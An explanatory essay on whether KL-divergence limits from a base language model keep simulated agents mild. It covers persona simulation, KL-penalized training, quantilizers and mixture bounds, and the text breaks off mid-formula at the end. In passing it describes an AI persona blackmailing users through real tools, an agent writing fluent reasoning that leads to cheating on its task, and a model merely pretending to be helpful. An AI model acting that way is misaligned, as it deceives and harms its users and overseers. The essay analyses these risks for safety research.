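# Does a small divergence from a base language model keep a simulated agent from optimizing strongly?

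## What is a simulated agent, and why might closeness to a base model make it mild?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, begin as predictors of text. A developer trains a neural network on an enormous amount of writing, mostly from the internet, until it assigns sensible probabilities to whatever comes next in a passage. Further training turns the predictor into an assistant that answers questions, writes software or carries out tasks on a computer, but often leaves it statistically close to the original predictor. Some AI safety researchers find this closeness reassuring. They argue that people wrote the text and seldom pursue a goal by every available means, so a model that still writes much as people do should pursue its goals with similar moderation. Whether they are right depends on what "close" means and on what kinds of character a text predictor can already write.

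### Prediction and the people behind the text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token, with no training in acting as an assistant.

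Good prediction takes more than grammar, because what comes next in a document depends heavily on who is writing it. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that language models sometimes pick this up: from the words so far they form approximate, partial representations of the likely author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and those representations then steer the continuation. One of his prompts describes a character named Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf at the same moment inside a vacuum chamber. With Pat introduced as a physicist, the text has Pat predict that both will fall at the same rate. With Pat introduced as someone who has never seen the demonstration, Pat predicts that the bowling ball will land first, and the narration then corrects the mistake and gives the right physics. A few words of description changed the character. The knowledge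 stayed in the model, since it turns up in the novice's story as well. (Andreas ran the prompts on a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, so the pair illustrates the mechanism without being a clean test of a base model.)

Andreas also trained a small network to predict 10,000 generated articles from an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author. Some authors believe one set of propositions, some believe a different set, and some believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article has ten propositions and a single author, whom the text never identifies. The trained network's own articles split almost evenly among the three types (31%, 33% and 36%). A linear classifier recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas fixed the starting state to the average for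 one type, the network produced that type's propositions 89% of the time.

Radford and colleagues found a similar result on real text in a 2017 experiment that Andreas retells. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found one neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable, well enough to predict ratings with 92% accuracy. Holding that neuron at its highest or lowest value set the tone of the reviews the network wrote. So a very small change inside a network can change whose writing the output resembles. These experiments concern opinions and moods, though, and moods are very different from goals.

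The essay *Simulators*, published in September 2022 by the pseudonymous writer janus, discusses characters that do have goals. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators*, a blog summary of the essay, janus argued that models like GPT fit none of the three categories into which earlier theorists had sorted future AI systems: agents that pursue a goal without further instruction, genies that carry out orders, and oracles that answer questions. On janus's account, a language model resembles a set of physical laws, which govern a politician without sharing the politician's ambitions. The trained network likewise supplies rules for how text continues, and characters with ambitions can appear in the text those rules produce. janus concluded that a predictor can simulate agents with any goal, and with any degree of skill at pursuing it, up to the limit of the predictor's own power. The analogy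 is about text unfolding step by step under learned rules, and it does not require the network to run an inner model of the physical world.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied the idea to chatbots. They proposed that a chatbot plays characters drawn from the novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews in its training text. Science fiction is full of AI systems that attack people to protect themselves, so a suitable prompt can bring out that character too. The paper adds that a model generates a probability distribution over characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than committing to one at the start, and that the distribution narrows as the conversation grows. It compares this to the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot just gives answers consistent with its earlier ones.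 If the other player asks the chatbot to regenerate the final reveal, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well.

Shanahan and his co-authors argue that a chatbot that threatens its user is not revealing a hidden true self, because the base model has no agenda of its own. They concede that the difference between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot" once the model can send email or use other tools, since a simulated blackmailer could then send real blackmail emails.

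A persona is a character, with traits, goals and a manner, that a language model can write as. A simulated agent is a persona that pursues goals over a text or a series of actions the model produces, such as commands on a computer. A strong optimizer is an agent that searches hard for the outcome that scores highest on its goal, including by unusual means. How nasty a persona is, how well the model solves problems and how intensely it pursues a goal can change separately, so neither a sinister manner nor a high exam score shows that the model is writing as a strong optimizer.

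### Measuring the distance between two models

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the same possible outputs. Let P be the changed model and Q the reference model, the one from which the divergence is measured. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper on how such limits can fail, has the standard definition:

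KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The divergence is the average logarithm of how many times likelier each possible output has become, weighted by how often the changed model produces that output.

Suppose a story can continue in only two ways, with an experiment succeeding or failing, and the base model gives each 50%. After further training, the model gives success 90% and failure 10%. Success is now 1.8 times as likely as before, and the natural logarithm of 1.8 is 0.588. Failure is a fifth as likely, and the logarithm of 0.2 is −1.609. The divergence is the average of these logarithms weighted by the new probabilities, 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609, or about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. One nat corresponds to a probability ratio of about 2.7, and 10 nats to about 22,000.

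The divergence depends on the order of the two models. Averaging over the base model's outputs instead gives 0.51 nats for the same pair. The gap is wider for a model that always has the experiment succeed. It lies only 0.69 nats from the base model, but the divergence in the opposite direction is infinite, because the base model writes failures half the time and the changed model never does. The direction that matters for training averages over the changed model's outputs. Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on training language models, calls this the reverse KL and explains that it penalizes a model for putting probability where the reference would not. The divergence therefore stays small if a model discards half of what the base model can write, but grows large if it writes things the base model would almost never write.

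Real outputs run to thousands of tokens, so a small divergence per token can add up to a large total. Total divergence is the KL divergence over a whole text or episode. It equals the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the texts that the changed model writes. Per-token divergence is that total divided by the number of tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token text has a total divergence of 10 nats. The per-token average also doesn't show where the divergence falls. It might spread thinly over every sentence, as a slight change of style would, or it might fall almost entirely on one early token that turns the text into a different story, with every later token just what the base model would have written from there.

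Published work measures KL divergence both per token and over whole sequences. *Catastrophic Goodhart* averages the divergence between two policies (rules that assign probabilities to actions in each situation) over the situations the changed policy reaches, which for a language model comes close to a per-token figure. Lambert's sample code sums the divergence over the whole sequence. A report that a model has "low KL" means little unless the reader knows which measure it uses and how long the texts were.

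### Training with a price on divergence

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and score. The model writes an answer, some procedure rates it, and the training algorithm makes highly rated answers more likely. For chatbots the rating usually comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the result directly. KL-penalized reinforcement learning subtracts a cost from each rating:

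net score = reward − β × KL(changed model ‖ reference model)

Lambert describes estimating the divergence by sampling an answer from the model in training, summing the log-probabilities of its tokens under that model, and subtracting the same sum under the reference model. The coefficient β is the penalty per nat of divergence. Many developers hold it constant. Lambert recounts that the first team to apply the method to language models instead chose a target divergence and used a controller to adjust β by at most 2% at a time to keep the model near the target.

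Developers adopted the penalty for practical reasons. *Catastrophic Goodhart* lists unstable behaviour and overfitting to the reward model as problems the penalty can prevent. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), who studied a small model on arithmetic, describe a balance between discovering new solutions and staying close enough to the pretrained model to keep its basic abilities.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the highest-scoring policy for a given reward and value of β. Its probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, and the reward is 0 for the ordinary answer and 1 for the unusual one. The best policy gives the unusual answer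 23% of the time when β is 1, and more than 99.9% of the time when β is 0.1. Even in the second case, the divergence is only 2.3 nats, because the reference model already gave the unusual answer 10% of the time.

According to RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference model is most often an instruction-trained model rather than the base model, and it can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. Penalizing divergence from such a reference keeps the new model near its immediate predecessor, which may already be some distance from the base model.

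Not all developers still use the penalty. Lambert reports that the teams behind GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models of 2026, trained without one. His own group dropped it from a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, after finding that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. Lambert also notes that reinforcement learning leans towards solutions near the starting point even without the penalty, because it reweights answers that the model itself has sampled. Closeness can therefore still be measured after training, whether or not developers used the penalty.

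### Mild optimization and the quantilizer

The worry that an agent maximizing a goal will exploit whatever the statement of the goal leaves out is older than language models. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Mild optimization, the hoped-for alternative, means pursuing a goal adequately without pushing towards the extreme of what would score best. But "adequately" is hard to define precisely. An agent told to stop at any result above some threshold may still build a maximizer, because that is an excellent way to clear the threshold.

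In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed an answer she called a quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as returning a random action from the top q proportion of that distribution, sorted by expected utility. For the stock-market task, a 10% quantilizer could draw 1,000 plans from a record of what human traders do, rank them by expected profit, and pick one of the best 100 at random. The result beats the average trader. A scheme to crash the market might rank first among all possible plans, but if human traders almost never attempt one, it will almost never be among the 1,000 drawn.

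A 10% quantilizer makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so, as Taylor showed, its expected harm is at most ten times that of following the trusted distribution. For a 1% quantilizer, the limit is a hundred times. If people rarely build a maximizer and hand their decisions over to it, the quantilizer will rarely do so either.

MIRI acknowledged that quantilizers depend entirely on the trusted distribution, and that they behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition matters especially for language models, since an agent that works for hours makes a long series of choices. If each choice can be up to ten times as likely as under the trusted distribution, a sequence of five choices can be up to 100,000 times as likely.

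### Quantilization by accident

Penalized reinforcement learning looks much like Taylor's proposal. Developers have some reason to trust the pretrained model's imitation of human writing, and the penalty limits how far the pursuit of reward can move the model away from it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) treats ChatGPT as the best-known case of a penalty that ties a model to a "(somewhat) trusted policy", meaning behaviour, usually that of human demonstrators, that people presume will avoid the outcomes they fear. In online discussions among alignment researchers, one participant has gone further and called the penalty a more elegant version of quantilization, which the field reached by accident. Engineers kept the penalty because the output degenerated without it, and it also put a bound on optimization.

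There is some support for the view that staying close to a base model makes an agent milder. Reward models are imperfect copies of human judgement, and a commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* doubts that people will ever give good feedback on the hardest tasks. The commenter regards staying close to existing data as an important defence against optimizing bad feedback. A second forum participant pointed out that game-playing systems of the 2010s often found bizarre solutions that scored well but defeated the purpose, and that language models seemed to do so less. For example, blowing up a burning building gets the person inside out quickly, but a model that learns by reweighting what it already tries will not learn to do this unless it sometimes tries explosives. The participant offered the comparison as an impression, without counting cases, and left open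 whether the cause was scale, imitation of people or the training objectives. The participant also noted that language models still have some tendency to find such solutions.

A reply in that discussion argues that the penalty works mostly sentence by sentence. It stops a model from drifting into gibberish but does little to regulate long-term plans or preferences, so the model can still produce long, well-written paragraphs that lead naturally to blatant cheating on the task. This is also an intuition with no measurement behind it, and taken literally it is not quite right, because the penalty adds up over every token, including the tokens that make up a plan. A stronger version of the argument is that the decision to cheat may add too little divergence for the penalty to prevent it. Suppose an agent writes 2,000 tokens of fluent reasoning, nearly all of it what the base model would have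 written at that point, and the few words where it decides to cheat add 5 nats of divergence. The average divergence is only 0.0025 nats per token. The reward for cheating may easily outweigh the penalty on 5 nats, and 5 nats is enough whenever the base model would have made the same choice about once in 150 tries.

A KL penalty also resembles a quantilizer only loosely. A quantilizer limits how much likelier any single action can become, whereas a KL penalty applies to an average over actions. The rule that multiplies each probability by exp(reward/β) puts no fixed ceiling on the multiplier for an action with a very high reward. The participant who proposed the accidental view added that developers can train in several stages, each with a penalty measured only from the stage before, and so move far from the original distribution in small steps.

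Taylor's quantilizer avoids handing control to a maximizer because people seldom do so. A base model trained on internet text, however, can write as a cautious accountant or as a rogue machine from science fiction, and if janus was right, it can write as agents more single-minded than the people whose text it learned from. In the accidental view, those personas are too rare to matter. But selecting a persona of probability p adds only log(1/p) to the divergence, and one choice of persona early in a text can govern everything after it. Does a total divergence of a few nats keep a simulated agent to mild optimization, or is it enough to turn a model that can write as almost anyone into one that reliably writes as a strong optimizer?

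## How much divergence does it cost to select one agent from many?

Selecting one agent can require very little divergence if the base model already gives that agent an appreciable share of its probability. The proof uses a single inequality.

Suppose a developer trains a language model on written records of chess games. People played almost all of them, but a strong chess engine, a program that searches through huge numbers of positions before each move, played one game in every 1,000. Suppose also that the model learns these records well. Before any moves appear, its probabilities are then the ones that would result from drawing a player at random, with the engine coming up once in 1,000 draws, and writing a game as that player. Statisticians call such a distribution a mixture:

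Q(x) = w₁·q₁(x) + w₂·q₂(x) + …

Here x is a whole text, qᵢ(x) is the probability that agent i would write it, and wᵢ is the agent's prior weight, its share of the base model's probability before any evidence about who is writing. The weights add up to one, and the engine's weight is 0.001.

No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms: Q(x) ≥ wᵢ·qᵢ(x). It follows that agent i makes no text more than 1/wᵢ times as likely as the base model does. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the texts agent i writes, so

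KL(qᵢ‖Q) ≤ log(1/wᵢ)

For the engine, the limit is log(1,000), or 6.9 nats, regardless of the length of the text. That averages 0.0069 nats per token over 1,000 tokens and 0.00069 over 10,000 tokens by the same player. With one character per token, 1,000 tokens is roughly one long game. The networks in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) used this encoding, and their limit of 1,023 characters held about 92 turns.

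The inequality is much older than language models. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* used it to study a predictor that doesn't know which of many sources produces a sequence. The predictor takes a weighted average of all the candidates' forecasts, and the inequality limits how far it falls behind one that knew the source from the beginning. Not knowing the source therefore does little harm to prediction. The same bound suggests that staying close to the average may not keep a single source from taking over.

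The limit holds for each text as well as on average. A model that always plays as the engine makes no game more than 1,000 times as likely as the base model does, which is the same limit that applies to a 0.1% quantilizer. If the engine's games rank above all the others, a 0.1% quantilizer that ranks games by quality of play returns only the engine's games.

The 6.9 nats are enough to select one player for one text. If a model plays ten separate games as the engine, and the base model would have drawn a new player for each, the total divergence is up to 69 nats.

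### Where in the text the cost falls

The moves in a game are evidence about who is playing. By Bayes' rule, the engine's weight after some moves x is its prior weight times q(x)/Q(x), where q is the engine. The divergence so far is therefore the average logarithm of the factor by which the moves have raised the engine's weight, so it grows as the moves identify the engine. A weight can't go above 1, so a weight that starts at 0.001 can rise by a factor of 1,000 at most, which gives the same bound on the divergence as before.

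Suppose the engine has one clear choice each turn, ordinary players would find that move half the time, and the opponent's moves carry no information. Each engine move then doubles the odds that the engine is playing.

| Engine moves so far | Weight on the engine | Divergence so far (nats) | Cost of the next engine move (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 3.4 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 51% | 6.2 | 0.28 |
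| 15 | 97% | 6.88 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.0005 |

By the twentieth move, the base model, conditioned on the same game, also predicts that the engine will keep playing. From then on, it gives almost the same probabilities as a model that always plays as the engine. The per-token divergence in the second half of the game is therefore almost zero, even though the engine chooses every move.

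Hutter's version of the result limits how often the engine and the base model can disagree. With a prior weight of 0.001, a text of any length has on average at most about 28 positions where the engine's probability for some token differs from the base model's by more than 50 percentage points.

In a real game, the divergence may build up later than the table suggests. Strong and weak players often open with the same memorized moves, which add no divergence because they don't distinguish the players. When Karvonen looked for an estimate of player strength inside his networks, he used turns 25 to 35 because he expected skill to be hard to read earlier. A simple classifier on the larger network's internal state distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the same classifier on an untrained network. If the records began with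 the players' names, the whole 6.9 nats would come from the few tokens that spell the engine's name, and the moves after that would add no divergence.

An agent outside the mixture requires far more divergence. Suppose the records contained no engine games, so the base model kept expecting an ordinary player however well the moves turned out. Each engine move would then add 0.69 nats, so 90 of them would add 62 nats, and the total would keep growing with the game. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a paper on training models to reason without an answer key, proves a similar result. If a model's reasoning departs from the reference at a constant fraction of positions, and each departure adds at least some fixed penalty, the total penalty grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning. This premise rules out a reference model that adapts to what it has read. If the reference already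 contains the selected agent, the premise fails after a few moves.

### How a reward reweights whole agents

So far nobody has explained why training would select the engine. The answer lies in the formula for the optimum of KL-penalized reinforcement learning, the reference model's probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as an update on evidence: the base model is the prior, and exp(reward/β) plays the part of the evidence. The proof rests on an identity, which Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in a few lines. If P* is the reweighted distribution and Z is the number that rescales it, then for any policy P

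net score = β·log Z − β·KL(P‖P*)

The first term is the same for every policy, so a policy scores β lower than P* for each nat of divergence from P*, and P* is the only optimum.

When the base model is a mixture, the formula acts on agents as well as on single texts. Substituting the sum gives

P*(x) = (1/Z) · Σ wᵢ·qᵢ(x)·exp(r(x)/β)

Let Aᵢ be the average of exp(r/β) over the texts that agent i writes. Training multiplies each agent's weight wᵢ by Aᵢ and divides by Z, so agent i has weight wᵢ·Aᵢ/Z in P*. It also shifts probability within each agent towards that agent's better-scoring texts.

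Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for any game that the engine plays and 0 for any other, with β at 0.1. Before rescaling, the engine's weight goes up by a factor of exp(10), about 22,000, while the other agents' weights stay the same. The engine's share becomes 0.001 × 22,026 / (0.001 × 22,026 + 0.999), or about 96%, and the divergence is 6.4 nats. Subtracting the penalty of 0.64 (β times the divergence) from the average reward of 0.96 leaves about 0.31, compared with 0.001 for the unchanged base model.

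| β | Engine's share after training | Total divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 6.9 |

The engine's share passes one half when β falls below about 0.145, where exp(1/β) equals the 999-to-1 odds against the engine. This gives some support to the view that the penalty produces mild behavior, because it does keep out agents that are rare enough. With β at 0.1 and a reward that never exceeds 1, an agent that played one game in a billion would finish with about 0.002% of the probability. Selecting it would take 20.7 nats of divergence, which is only about 0.02 per token over 1,000 tokens, but the total penalty would be more than twice the maximum reward. The penalty filters agents by how rare they are, which need not match how dangerous they are.

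Rewarding the engine by name is artificial, and the outcome can be very different when the reward is for winning. Suppose a win earns a reward of 1, the engine wins 95% of its games and ordinary players win half of theirs. With β still at 0.1, the engine's share rises only from 0.10% to 0.19%, because training can collect nearly all the reward by keeping the games ordinary players win and dropping the ones they lose. If the opponent is so strong that ordinary players win once in 10,000 games and the engine wins half the time, the engine's share after training is about 78%.

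Dymetman shows that, with these 0-or-1 rewards, the optimum approaches the base model conditioned on success as β shrinks towards zero. This removes every failure and keeps the successes in their original proportions. Of all the distributions that always succeed, this one is closest to the base model, with a divergence of log(1/s), where s is the base model's success rate. In the hard version of the chess task, s is about 0.0006, so perfect success requires a divergence of 7.4 nats, and the engine writes 83% of the winning games. A reward therefore selects strong agents when ordinary agents almost never earn it, but barely changes the mixture when average players can manage the task.

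The penalty also favors selecting an agent over other ways to earn reward. Without it, a model that writes the same winning game every time earns as much as one that plays well in every position. But the base model gives any particular long game a tiny probability, so the penalty for repeating one game is large. If the base model gave each of 90 moves a probability of one half, writing that game every time would produce a divergence of at least 62 nats. Playing as the engine earns the reward with about a ninth of that divergence.

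If the score depended on an agent's manner or goals instead of its skill, training would reweight agents by those in the same way. If two agents score equally, training leaves their relative weights as they were in the base model. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues raise this problem for training on helpfulness in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). "This is a very helpful AI" and "This is an AI pretending to be helpful" both fit a high score, and the reward alone can't determine which of them the model ends up writing as.

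For systems that take actions, *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the same optimum for whole trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions. A policy can change the probabilities of its own actions but not those of the environment's responses, so when the environment responds at random, the exact optimum differs from the simple product.

### Does training reach the optimum?

Real training may not reach the optimum that the formula describes. Hubinger and colleagues use "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" for the claim that a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback still predicts text, but much as if it had been told a fact about the document. They see a KL penalty as one reason to expect this and mode collapse as a reason to doubt it. In mode collapse, trained models tend to settle on a few high-scoring answers and stop producing others that are just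 as good. At the theoretical optimum, equally good answers would keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model.

Dymetman's explanation is that a real network can't represent every distribution, so it has to settle for the closest one it can represent. As β falls, the score depends more on avoiding failures and less on matching the proportions of the successes, so a network that writes a handful of safe answers can score better than one that covers all the successes but fails slightly more often. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show that with a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers, the target distribution itself tends to concentrate on one high-reward region, whichever algorithm is used. This can be consistent with Dymetman's limit, because if one kind of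 success is 100 times as common in the base model as another, keeping the old proportions already gives it 99% of the probability. In the easy chess task, the high-reward region is the ordinary players who win.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian account doesn't yet explain why, as other researchers had found, average reward grows roughly with the square root of the divergence during training. The reweighting formula is therefore best taken as a description of what the objective favours, not of where a given training run ends. It shows that a policy a few nats from the base model can gain enough reward to outweigh its small penalty, so the penalty doesn't necessarily rule out such a policy.

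### What a prompt costs

Selecting an agent doesn't require training or any other change to the model's weights. If the game records start with a header that names the players, a user can type a header with the engine's name, and the base model will continue the game as that engine.

Suppose a procedure always starts with a prompt C and then lets the base model write. It makes every text that begins with C more likely by the same factor, 1/Q(C), and never produces any other text. Its divergence from the unprompted base model, counted over prompt and continuation together, is therefore exactly log(1/Q(C)). If C is the engine's header and one record in 1,000 has it, the divergence is 6.9 nats, the same as before. Relative to the base model prompted with the same header, the divergence is zero because the two distributions are identical.

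The moves on the board are the same either way, but the reference has changed, and the choice of reference can decide the answer to a question about safety. In KL-penalized training, both models usually receive the same prompt, so the penalty covers only what training adds, not the character the prompt brings out. If a developer puts a description of a ruthless stock trader at the top of every conversation, and the base model would write as a ruthless trader after reading it, a measured divergence of zero doesn't show how ruthless the trader is.

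A prompt can also produce a large divergence from the unprompted model without selecting a particular agent. Suppose the header also gives one of 1,000 equally common dates and one of 100 equally common cities. These details add 11.5 nats but don't affect the quality of play. The size of the divergence alone therefore doesn't show whether the prompt has changed the player.

A prompt changes the agents' weights, and so changes how much divergence training needs to select one of them. After a prompt, selecting an agent takes at most log(1/w) nats, where w is the agent's weight given that prompt. If a mention of a computer tournament raised the engine's weight from 0.1% to 10%, training would need only 2.3 nats to make the engine certain. A prompt can also lower an agent's weight. When Karvonen started games with 20 random moves, his larger network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess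 engine Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. He suggests that the network treated the random moves as evidence of poor players and continued accordingly. Consistent with this, his skill classifier labelled 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. Selecting a strong player after such an opening would take more divergence than selecting one at the start of a game.

When the relevant text is too long for a prompt, Hubinger and colleagues suggest training the model further on it. They treat this as another way of supplying evidence, similar to the original training. On that view, a prompt and ordinary fine-tuning both change the probabilities of the characters a model can write as. Only fine-tuning does this by changing the network's weights, so only its effect would show up in a comparison of two networks.

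### What the derivation takes for granted

The bound is a theorem about mixtures, and it doesn't prove that the agent is in the mixture. An agent q is in the base model with weight w if the base model gives every text at least w times the probability that q gives it. We can then write the base model as w·q plus a remainder, whatever happens inside the network. We can measure the average by taking games that the engine has played and comparing the base model's probability for each with the engine's own. Whether real base models contain capable and single-minded agents with appreciable weight is an empirical question. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* studies the general worry theoretically, using algorithmic information theory.

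Having an agent's texts in the training data doesn't guarantee that the model can reproduce the agent. Karvonen's larger network won 64% of its points against an opponent rated about 1300, although the players in its data averaged about 1690. A dataset of that size with one engine game in 1,000 would hold 16,000 engine games. A small network could learn from them that engines exist, and roughly how they play, without being able to calculate their moves. Its mixture would then contain only a poor copy of the engine. Hutter shows that the divergence in this case is at most log(1/w) + c, where w is the copy's weight in the mixture and c is the divergence of the agent from its copy. The bound is useful only if c stays small as the text grows. If the copy gives the engine's move a probability of 80%, each move adds 0.22 nats, and 90 moves add 20 nats to the original 6.9. Selecting the copy still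 takes only 6.9 nats, but the copy plays no better than the network is able to.

The derivation also assumes that one agent writes the whole text, but many documents, such as forum threads, switch between authors. If the base model assigns probability h to a change of author at each token, keeping the same agent for n tokens adds about n·h nats to the divergence. If the author changes every 1,000 tokens on average, that is about one extra nat for a 1,000-token text. Long tasks would require an agent to persist well beyond the length of most documents, so the probability that base models assign to a single author over such lengths matters more for these tasks than for a chess game.

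It is less clear whether a neural network behaves like a mixture at all. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) note that a model's distribution over text can always be decomposed into components, for example by the source of the training text. They then assume that one component behaves badly and differs reliably from the rest, and show that the model's divergence from that component shrinks as text in its style accumulates, as in the chess table. For two attitudes in LLaMA-family models, they estimate log(1/w) at between 18 and 30 nats, or weights from about one in 66 million down to one in ten trillion. Such components are much rarer than the engine, but selecting one would still take only 0.018 to 0.030 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. The estimates are loose because they use separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins for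 the true components, which Wolf and colleagues acknowledge nobody can extract from a model. A stand-in that differs from the component it represents would add Hutter's constant c to the figure and make the component look rarer than it is.

Maia-2, a chess network that predicts human moves for a stated player rating, simulates novices and experts that have nearly the same information about the board but use it differently. The rating selects one of 11 learned vectors, which changes how the network processes a position while all other weights stay fixed. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which the network blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. They then trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal state. Average accuracy was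 about 96%, and for a typical concept it varied by only 0.57 percentage points across the 11 ratings. Classifiers trained at one rating were only modestly less accurate at the others.

So Maia-2 uses the same parameters for all of its players rather than a separate program for each. The bound still holds, because it concerns only the probabilities of texts, and a shared computation can produce the probabilities of a mixture. In a true mixture, training could raise the engine's weight without changing any player's style. When players share parameters, an update that favours one can also change how the others play, including in positions that the training never covered. The resulting model might then lie further from the base model than log(1/w), partly because of unintended changes to the other players.

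## What does a limit on divergence guarantee?

A few nats can be enough to select a rare agent, but a limit on divergence still caps how likely any outcome can become, given its probability under the reference model. This cap is much lower when the limit applies to every output separately than when it applies to an average over outputs, as a limit on KL divergence does.

### Every output, or the average output

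A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction f of its trusted distribution makes no output more than 1/f times as likely as it was. An event A is a set of outputs, such as all the trading plans that crash the market, and adding up over the set gives

P(A) ≤ Q(A)/f

The same multiplier applies to expected cost, for any cost that is never negative, including one the designers never thought of. According to *When to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that no other strategy can guarantee a better worst case. If a strategy makes some output more than 1/f times as likely, all the hidden harm might lie in that output. Among strategies that stay within the cap, the quantilizer also scores highest, because it makes the best-scoring outputs as likely as the cap allows.

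A KL limit gives a weaker promise, which Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, prove on the way to results in statistics. Sort all outputs into two bins, those in A and the rest. Merging outputs can't increase the divergence between two distributions, so if the full divergence is at most K nats, the divergence between the two-bin versions is too. Rearranging that, and using the fact that a two-way split never has more than log 2 nats of uncertainty, gives

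P(A) ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/Q(A))

Under a limit of 10 nats, an event that the reference model would produce once in a billion episodes can happen about half the time (10.7/20.7). A quantilizer that lies 10 nats from its trusted distribution keeps one output in 22,026, and it produces the same event at most about 2 times in 100,000.

| Probability under the reference | Ceiling with a 10-nat KL limit | Ceiling with a 10-nat quantilizer |
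|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 77% | 2.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 52% | 2 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 39% | 2 in 100 million |
| 1 in 10³⁰ | 15% | 2 in 10²⁶ |

The KL ceiling barely moves because it depends on the logarithm of the reference probability. A model can come very close to it by flipping a coin at the start of each episode, producing the one-in-a-billion event on heads and writing whatever the reference would have written on tails. The outputs on heads become about 500 million times as likely as before, a log-ratio of 20, and the outputs on tails become about half as likely, a log-ratio of −0.7. The KL divergence is the average of the two, which is close to 10 nats. A quantilizer can't do this, because behaving ordinarily on tails doesn't let it make the outputs on heads any more likely.

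Even a very small total divergence leaves room for rare disasters. With only 0.01 nats over a whole episode, the two-bin calculation allows the one-in-a-billion event about once in 1,250 episodes, 800,000 times its old rate. (The simplified formula gives a looser ceiling of 3%, because log 2 swamps a K that small.)

These ceilings are the most a limit permits, and training may produce something milder. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1 and training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective. The reweighting formula multiplies each probability by exp(reward/β) and then divides by a number that is at least 1, so no output becomes more than exp(1/β) times as likely. With β at 0.1, that is a factor of 22,026, the same cap as the quantilizer in the table, so the quantilizer's guarantee would apply. But real training may stop elsewhere, and Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic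 Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, points out that most reward models have no upper bound on their scores, because their last layer is a plain linear output. Without both a bounded reward and an exact optimum, only the weaker average limit remains.

### Best-of-n sampling

*Quantilization*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. The most similar method in common use is best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws n answers from the reference model, scores them with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites several experiments in which this method gave a better trade-off between quality and divergence than KL-penalized reinforcement learning. Meta used best-of-n sampling to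 produce training examples for its Llama 2 models.

Best-of-n sampling can only return an answer it drew, and the chance that a given kind of answer appears among n draws is at most n times its chance in one draw. So best-of-1,000 makes no kind of answer more than 1,000 times as likely as in a single draw, which is the same limit a 0.1% quantilizer has.

Its divergence from the reference model is at most

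log n − (n−1)/n

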